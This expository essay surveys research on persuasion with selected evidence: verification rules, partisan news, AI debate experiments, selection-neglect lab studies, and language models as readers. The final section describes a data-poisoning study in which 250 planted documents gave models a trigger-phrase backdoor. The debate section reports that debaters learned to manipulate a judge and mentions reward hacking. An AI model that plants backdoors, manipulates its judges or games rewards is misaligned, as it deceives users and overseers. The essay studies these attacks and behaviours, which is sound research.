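Suppose an employer wants to hire an applicant only if their average performance in two previous jobs was at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. All combinations of scores are equally likely, and the employer has time to call only one former boss. If the employer ignores what the applicant says and always asks about the first job, the best rule is to hire anyone who scored at least 0.5 in that job. This rule gives the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

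The employer could instead let the applicant choose which boss to call. With the same pass mark of 0.5, the error rate is still a quarter, because applicants choose the boss from their better job and too many get hired. Raising the pass mark to 2/3 lowers the error rate to 1/6, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better. Evidence selected by the applicant therefore helps the employer if the pass mark is set to allow for the selection.

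The proof uses the L-principle. Suppose three applicants all claim to have done well in both jobs. Anna did, Ben did well only in the first, and Carla only in the second. The employer wants to hire only Anna. Rejecting the claim turns Anna away, checking only the first job lets Ben through, and checking only the second lets Carla through. Each response is wrong for at least one applicant, so if the employer picks among them at random, with any odds, the three applicants' probabilities of being misjudged add up to at least 1.

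Random checks can help when neither fact means much alone. In another of their examples, a judge wants to release a suspect only if two witnesses contradict each other, but has time to investigate only one of them. Suppose each witness named one of ten possible times for the crime, and all 100 combinations are equally likely. The suspect's lawyer always says that the testimonies conflict. The judge can ask the lawyer what time each witness named, then pick a witness at random and release the suspect if the lawyer described that testimony correctly. When the witnesses agree, the lawyer has to misstate one testimony and is caught half the time. The witnesses agree in 10 percent of cases, so the judge wrongly releases the suspect in 5 percent. The best rule that doesn't use chance is wrong in 9 percent.

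With two facts, the best rule never errs more than a third of the time. Let δ be the probability that the request deserves acceptance. Rejecting everyone gives an error rate of δ. Checking one claim at random gives an error rate of at most (1 − δ)/2, because only undeserving speakers have to lie and the check catches them at least half the time. These two rates can't both exceed 1/3.

Real checks are often imperfect. Silva (2024), in *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification*, finds that when they are, whether hearing the sender's claims helps at all depends on how the check's result relates to what the sender knows.

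*Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a sender addressing many people who can pay to verify the message. In this model, lowering the cost of verification makes the sender's best message less informative, because extreme public beliefs prompt more people to check.

### Drawing a random sample

A learner who can inspect evidence at random may need very little of it. In the LessWrong coin problem, the sender could pick 100 of 2,000 tosses to support either coin. If the learner instead draws 21 tosses at random and goes with the majority, the answer will be right 94 percent of the time, and with only five tosses it will be right 79 percent of the time. The learner doesn't need to know anything about the sender's motives or selection rule.

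The learner must sample from the complete record. If a landlord supplies a list of former tenants that omits the unhappy ones, calling a random name on it is no better than reading a letter the landlord picked. Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare facts. If one page in a 2,000-page file proves fraud, an opponent who has read the file would point to that page, while a random sample of 21 pages has only about a 1 percent chance of including it.

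### Two camps of unknown reliability

*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* considers a reader who hears from two partisan camps but, unlike Milgrom and Roberts's learner, can't verify what each side shows. The post argues that even a perfectly rational reader may be unable to work out what to believe.

In this argument, the reader's beliefs form a Bayesian network, a set of uncertain claims linked by probabilities. Computer scientists have shown that updating such networks, even approximately, is intractable in general, so the time required can grow impractically fast as the network gets larger. According to the post, partisan news is a hard case because the reader has two self-reinforcing sets of beliefs to choose from. One more report might justify switching from one set to the other, but the reader can't feasibly work out which report should do so.

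An example shows how the reinforcement works. Suppose each camp independently has a 50 percent chance of being honest about everything, and otherwise always repeats its party line. A reader is 90 percent sure of a claim that the left camp's line affirms and the right camp's line denies. Each camp then reports what its line says. The two reports cancel out, so the reader stays 90 percent sure of the claim, but now gives the left camp a 45 percent chance of being honest and the right camp only 5 percent. After the same reports, a reader who started at 10 percent would give the left camp 5 percent and the right camp 45 percent.

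These judgements also affect beliefs about other topics. If the camps disagree about a second claim and the first reader had no opinion on it, that reader will give the left camp's version a probability of 63 percent.

But after the camps have disagreed about ten claims, nine of which the reader had no opinion on, the reader is more than 99 percent sure that neither camp is honest. Constant disagreement is more likely if both camps follow a party line than if one is honest. This supports a reply to the post, which said the easy solution is to let neither camp persuade you.

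Lock-in does occur if the reader is certain that exactly one camp is honest. The reader then gives every claim from the left camp a 90 percent probability, however many there are. If the reader checked one of those claims and found it false, they would reverse their judgment of all the others at once. The post describes this kind of sudden switch, but here it is easy to see what should trigger it.

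Another reply pointed out that readers can often make such checks by reading a proposed law, a court ruling or a scientific paper and comparing it with the coverage. Readers can also learn from a camp's statements that contradict its own position. In this example, only an honest camp would make such a statement, so a single one would show that the camp is honest.

The computing problem may not affect most readers. In the example, there are only four combinations of honest and partisan camps. With 20 sources that may each be honest or not, there are about a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly if the disputed claims are otherwise unrelated. With hundreds of sources, checking every combination is impossible, although there may be a shortcut.

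One commenter objected that if updating on anything is intractable, the result isn't specifically about partisan news. Someone in the same discussion claimed that approximate updating is fast when no probability in the network is close to 0 or 1. Another commenter asked for a mathematical definition of the network and a proof. The post has neither, so it doesn't show that partisan news is one of the hard cases.

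### Debate experiments

AI safety researchers have tested opposed senders as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge. The proposal relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. In an early experiment, the judge classified an image from a few pixels that the debaters had picked.

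Later experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is right only half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate. More skilled debaters made debate work better but consultancy work worse. This would make sense if a lone advocate uses skill to hide evidence, while an opponent uses it to expose what is hidden. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors in human consultancies occurred because the consultant obscured relevant evidence.

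The benefit may come from seeing both sides' evidence and not from the argument between them. The trusting tenant, for example, needed only to see both sets of letters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training debaters to win raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants didn't help. Judges were 77 percent accurate with a debate, but they did about as well with two separate consultants, one for each answer. The consultants couldn't see each other's arguments, so they couldn't rebut them.

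Debate has a weaker record when the judge can already see the relevant information. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that debate did not work well when the debaters and judge had the same abilities and information.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic could help a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, and its score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In three of five pairs of models, adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points compared with letting the judge hear only the model that proposed the answer. The other two pairs showed no significant change.

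In the three successful pairs, judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers. The critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

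The newest results, from October 2026, are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people and AI models to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology, before and after reading arguments by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows some of the results. The AI judges in it had no beliefs added to their instructions.

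| Judge | Arguments | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One advocate | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People who read a debate improved by a statistically significant amount, but they started below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Their final score, equivalent to 53 correct answers out of 92, isn't clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's judgements in a vote weighted by confidence did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Group discussion after the debate produced no significant further improvement.

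Among the AI judges in the table, debate significantly helped GPT-5.2 and significantly harmed the much smaller Gemma model. The stronger AI judges already got most of the answers right, so debate could help them less than it could help people.

Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the general topic. After reading both sides, Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 percent with true beliefs and fell from 13 to 8 percent with false ones. This resembles the reader who trusts whichever camp agrees with them, though the model may just have been following its instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with false beliefs improved from 4 percent, but only to 20 percent.

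Debaters rewarded for winning in training may also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 papers on this. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on math problems but also taught the debaters to manipulate the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than a standard method that uses AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model scores well without doing what its trainers wanted.

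## How people and language models respond to selected evidence

Many of the results so far depend on whether the learner allows for selection. Experimenters can test this with games in which they know the selection rule and can calculate the correct answer. In these games, people usually adjust in the right direction but too little, and individuals differ widely.

### Averaging what is on the screen

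Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked participants at the University of Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers. A computer drew each number at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding others at random only if there were fewer than three of these. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

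Suppose a participant sees 150, guesses high, and then sees 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers must be below 100, so each is 70 on average and the best estimate is 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. In this task, the 74 participants who had to allow for the missing numbers answered 119 on average. Another 38 participants saw a 70 in place of each missing number and answered 110 on average.

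Both groups had the same information, so the difference measures how much people neglected what they couldn't see. Enke uses a scale on which 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the average of the visible numbers. Across eight tasks, hiding the other numbers moved answers by 0.4 to 0.6 on this scale and lowered the expected payment for accuracy from €10.32 to €6.33.

Enke looked for the rule that best fitted each participant's answers, including those from two variants of the experiment. By this measure, about 60 percent of participants were either exactly correct or completely neglectful, so most people did not correct about halfway. The answers were noisy, and only 53 percent of participants followed any rule consistently, but 87 percent of those were at one of the two extremes.

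Enke's further experiments suggest that many of the neglectful participants never thought about the missing numbers, rather than knowing about them but not how to allow for them. In one experiment, the computer hid four of eight numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for. Participants only had to count each hidden number as 100. If the visible numbers averaged 130, for example, the best estimate was 115. Many participants still gave the average of the four numbers they could see.

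In another experiment, every missing number was a 70 if the participant had guessed high. In one task, some participants saw four 130s, while others saw 150, 104, 148 and 114. Both groups had to account for two missing 70s, and the correct answers were almost the same (110 and 109). Across such tasks, neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 higher with the messier numbers, apparently because the arithmetic distracted people from what was missing.

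A short on-screen reminder to consider the unseen numbers cut neglect by about half. Laziness doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the neglect. People who took longer neglected less, but the relationship was so weak that, taken at face value, people would need about four extra minutes per task, on top of an average of 48 seconds, to go from full neglect to the correct answer.

In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where people could learn from other investors' results. The neglect was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. This makes sense if people see results only for projects that somebody funded, because skilled investors avoid bad projects, so the visible results make the average project look better than it is.

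### Silence and the best of many draws

Enke's computer had nothing to gain from the participants' answers, and people might be more suspicious of a sender with an obvious motive. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a game where a sender could reveal or withhold private information from a receiver. Contrary to the unraveling argument, senders withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, so they had good reason to stay silent.

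*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compares how people respond to silence and to selection. In the experiment, 414 students in New York played 30 rounds as either senders or receivers. In each round, a computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and drew balls marked A, B, C or D from it. In the red urn, 45 percent of balls were As and 10 percent were Ds. In the yellow urn, these proportions were reversed. The sender saw the urn's colour and all the balls drawn, and could show the receiver up to a fixed number of them. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more when the stated probability was higher.

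If the sender has only one ball and shows an A, the probability that the urn is red is 0.45 / 0.55, or 82 percent. If the sender always shows the best of 50 balls, an A is almost no evidence, because 50 balls drawn from a yellow urn include at least one A 99.5 percent of the time. The probability that the urn is red is then barely above 50 percent. After seeing an A, receivers' average estimate of that probability was 82 percent in the first case and 64 percent in the second.

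Some of that 14-point difference was justified, because some senders avoided showing an A from a yellow urn. Farina and colleagues therefore compared receivers' guesses with how often the urn was red when senders showed the same balls. The table gives the results from the last 15 rounds. The correlations measure how closely guesses tracked the urn's true colour, and the last column shows what a perfect Bayesian could have achieved with the same messages.

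| Balls drawn | Balls the sender could show | Average guess too high by (points) | Correlation with the truth, receivers | Correlation with the truth, perfect Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.6 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1 | 11.7 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 1 | 10.0 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.2 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 3 | 5.3 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 3 | 12.1 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

Receivers became more sceptical when senders had more balls to choose from. For messages that looked equally good, they lowered their guesses by about two thirds of the correct amount in three of the four comparisons, and by four fifths in the other.

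When the sender could show every ball but showed none, guesses were 10 to 15 points too high. When the sender filled the available places with balls picked from 10 or 50, guesses were 5 to 12 points too high. The errors were similar in size, but selection caused more error overall because it was far more common. A sender with 50 balls nearly always has good ones to show, so rarely needs to show none. Farina and colleagues can explain the pattern by assuming that some receivers are fully rational and others take everything at face value. These groups resemble the two main types in Enke's data.

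Most senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts, and 56 percent of them followed the most selective strategy in at least four fifths of the later rounds. A minority showed the best balls when the urn was red but held back when it was yellow, although this cost them money. When senders could show three balls, this group made up 9 percent of senders with 10 balls and 17 percent of senders with 50. Their reluctance to mislead made messages more informative than the theory predicts in most versions of the game.

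This also makes it harder to predict the effect of requiring senders to disclose everything. The rule stops dishonest senders from hiding bad evidence, but it also stops scrupulous ones from withholding good evidence that would mislead. In a simulation of the one-ball game, mandatory disclosure raised the correlation between guesses and the truth from 0.32 to 0.34 at most. Letting senders show three balls instead of one raised it from 0.26 to 0.62 when they had ten to choose from, but didn't help when they had 50.

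Receivers can also miss connections between facts. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they had two attributes to reveal instead of one. They expected receivers to be especially suspicious of a sender who revealed only one of the two, but receivers were not.

### A researcher who peeks first

Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, ran an experiment at the CIRANO laboratory in Montreal to test a simple model of sample selection. A project consists of two bins of 50 balls. The balls in each bin are either all red or all blue, with equal probability. Each red ball is worth one point, so the project is worth 0, 50 or 100 points. One player, the researcher, picks one bin to open. Another, the evaluator, sees the colour and decides whether to accept the project at a known cost. The researcher benefits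 only if the evaluator accepts.

In the second half of each session, the researcher secretly saw the colour of one bin before choosing which to open. The best strategy is to open that bin if it is red and the other one if it is blue. A red result then rules out only the possibility that both bins are blue. The other three combinations are equally likely, so the project is worth (100 + 50 + 50) / 3 = 66.7 on average, compared with 75 if the researcher had chosen blindly. A blue result means that both bins are blue, so the project is worth nothing, compared with an average of 25 if the researcher had chosen blindly.

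Eighteen evaluators played with human researchers, and another 18 played with robots that always followed the best strategy. The 18 human researchers followed that strategy 83.9 percent of the time. The table covers the two situations in which the researcher's secret knowledge should reverse the evaluator's decision.

| Result and cost | Did the researcher peek? | Average value, if the researcher follows the strategy | Correct decision | Accepted, human researchers | Accepted, robots |
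|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, cost 70 | No | 75 | Accept | 51% | 65% |
| Red, cost 70 | Yes | 66.7 | Reject | 46% | 46% |
| Blue, cost 10 | No | 25 | Accept | 60% | 88% |
| Blue, cost 10 | Yes | 0 | Reject | 43% | 37% |

Evaluators moved in the right direction each time, but not nearly far enough. The red results are a weak test, because wrongly accepting a project loses only about 3 points on average. Paying 10 points for a worthless project is a clearer mistake, but evaluators facing human researchers had some excuse. Those researchers departed from the best strategy about one time in six, so a project with a blue result was worth about 12 points on average, slightly more than it cost. Evaluators facing robots didn't have this excuse, but they still accepted 37 percent of the worthless projects.

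Peeking therefore helped the researchers whatever the cost of accepting. If the evaluators had been fully rational, the chance to peek would sometimes have hurt the researchers by making evaluators suspicious. Evaluators also benefited when the cost was low enough for a single red bin to justify accepting, because a researcher who looks for a red bin usually finds one if it exists.

The experiment was small. Everyone played the version without peeking first, so some evaluators may have kept to habits they formed in the first half.

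### Weak evidence that backfires

People sometimes discount evidence so heavily when its source wants to persuade them that they end up believing the source's claim less. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. For example, a juror may become less confident of a defendant's guilt after a prosecutor calls just one unconvincing witness, because a prosecutor with better evidence would have used it.

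Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, studied this online with 723 people. In their game, there are five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, and two contestants who can each show one stick to a judge. One contestant wants the judge to decide that the average length is more than 5 inches, and the other wants the judge to decide it is less. Participants first looked at an example set and said which stick each contestant would show. Then they acted as the judge, seeing one stick and moving a slider to indicate what they believed about the average.

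About two thirds of participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants saw a weak stick, such as a 6-inch one used to argue for "longer", their belief in the contestant's claim averaged 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. Among participants who didn't expect the strongest evidence, it averaged 50.1. The weak evidence therefore backfired only among people who thought the contestant would have shown a stronger stick if possible.

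Even the sceptical participants, with a belief of 34.7, didn't correct enough if every whole number of inches from 1 to 9 is equally likely and the contestant always shows the longest stick. If that stick is 6 inches, none of the others is longer, so the probability that the average exceeds 5 inches is only about 3 percent. It rises to 20 percent for a 7-inch stick, 46 percent for an 8-inch one and 69 percent for a 9-inch one. However, a belief of 34.7 would be about right for someone who thought that the contestant picked a stick at random slightly more than half the time.

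Barnett and colleagues note that the two groups might have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid, though they tried to rule this out. All the participants had also just considered what the contestants would show, which may have prompted them to think about it when judging. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people reason this way unprompted.

### What helps people correct

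People seem to do better with selected evidence when something makes them think about the missing evidence as they form a belief. The best support for this is Enke's reminder, which gave participants no new information about the numbers. The stick experiment fits too, but it differed from Enke's in many ways. For example, its participants could respond correctly to a weak stick without doing any arithmetic. Knowing the selection rule isn't enough, since Enke's participants knew it and many ignored it. The urn and bin experiments show that knowing the sender's motive isn't enough either.

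The experiments seem to conflict on the effect of feedback. Feedback made receivers more suspicious of silence in Jin and colleagues' experiment, and in many versions of the urn game receivers became more sceptical over the rounds. But in one of Enke's experiments, feedback on six earlier tasks made no difference. One possible reason is that a learner who sees only the outcome may blame a mistake on bad luck. Enke told participants only the correct average and what they would have earned, whereas the urn players saw all the balls the sender could have shown.

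Warnings can also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings for people talking to an AI model about politics. A general warning was that such models can have motives other than accuracy and may present information selectively. A more specific warning added that the AI had been instructed to persuade the reader to agree, or to disagree, with the position under discussion. The specific warning gives the reader the sender's motive, which a learner in a disclosure game is assumed to know. But a warned reader may also dismiss good evidence, so a smaller change of opinion isn't necessarily a more accurate one.

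### Language models as readers

A language model that searches the web for a user also relies on evidence that other people chose. Researchers use the term vigilance for the ability to allow for a source's motives and reliability. According to *Beyond Skepticism* (2026), a vigilant listener uses beliefs about a speaker's trustworthiness and incentives to judge how much the speaker's words should change the listener's own beliefs. The paper suggests that several known failures of language models, including sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth), could reflect a lack of vigilance. People have at least some vigilance. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites evidence that they find scientific research less credible when they learn that it was privately funded.

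A model has to recognise a source's motives before it can discount the source for them. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) found that models judge a whistleblower more charitably than people do, giving lower ratings for self-interest and intent to harm and higher ones for duty and concern for others. The researchers also used linear probes, which estimate how strongly a concept is present in a model's internal activity. The probes agreed with the ratings for the two bad motives, so politeness alone doesn't explain why those ratings were low. Ratings for the two good motives were higher than the probes indicated. Shifting the internal activity towards a bad motive raised the ratings of both bad motives to the human level.

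A model that underestimates self-interest might trust sources too much when they have something to gain. But a model that rates a whistleblower's motives generously may still be suspicious of a salesperson, and people's own ratings may be wrong. Ratings of motives also don't show how much the model would believe what the whistleblower said.

In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after reading a single advocate's arguments. This is evidence that one-sided arguments can mislead a model, but it doesn't measure how well the model updates, because there is no agreed likelihood ratio for a written argument. In the urn game, the correct probability can be calculated, so an experimenter could give a language model the same balls and information about the sender and compare its answer with that probability.

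### Planted training documents

Manipulated text may also enter a language model's training data, since much of that data comes from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much of this text an adversary needs to plant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

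The attack needed about the same number of planted documents at every model size. It worked on all the models with 250 documents and failed with 100. The larger models trained on much more clean text, so 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that an adversary needs to plant a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to attack.

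Robust statistics also usually limits the adversary to a fraction ε of the data, but that fraction can be misleading when the adversary has a narrow target. If the trigger phrase never appears in honest text, every document that contains it comes from the adversary. Even billions of honest documents can't offset the planted ones, because they contain no evidence about what follows the phrase. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could change a model's output about a widely discussed subject, where honest text would contradict them.

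Language models learn by predicting text, and gibberish is the right prediction after a phrase that gibberish always followed in the training data, so the result is also not a failure of updating in the ordinary sense. The model makes the same mistake as a naive learner who treats whatever the adversary supplied as a fair sample.

Souly and colleagues also found that the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a model into a useful assistant. In a separate experiment, they created a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training the model on clean text. The backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the planted documents into the earlier training data. They tried only three mixtures and don't draw a general rule about how much clean training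 would be enough to remove the backdoor.
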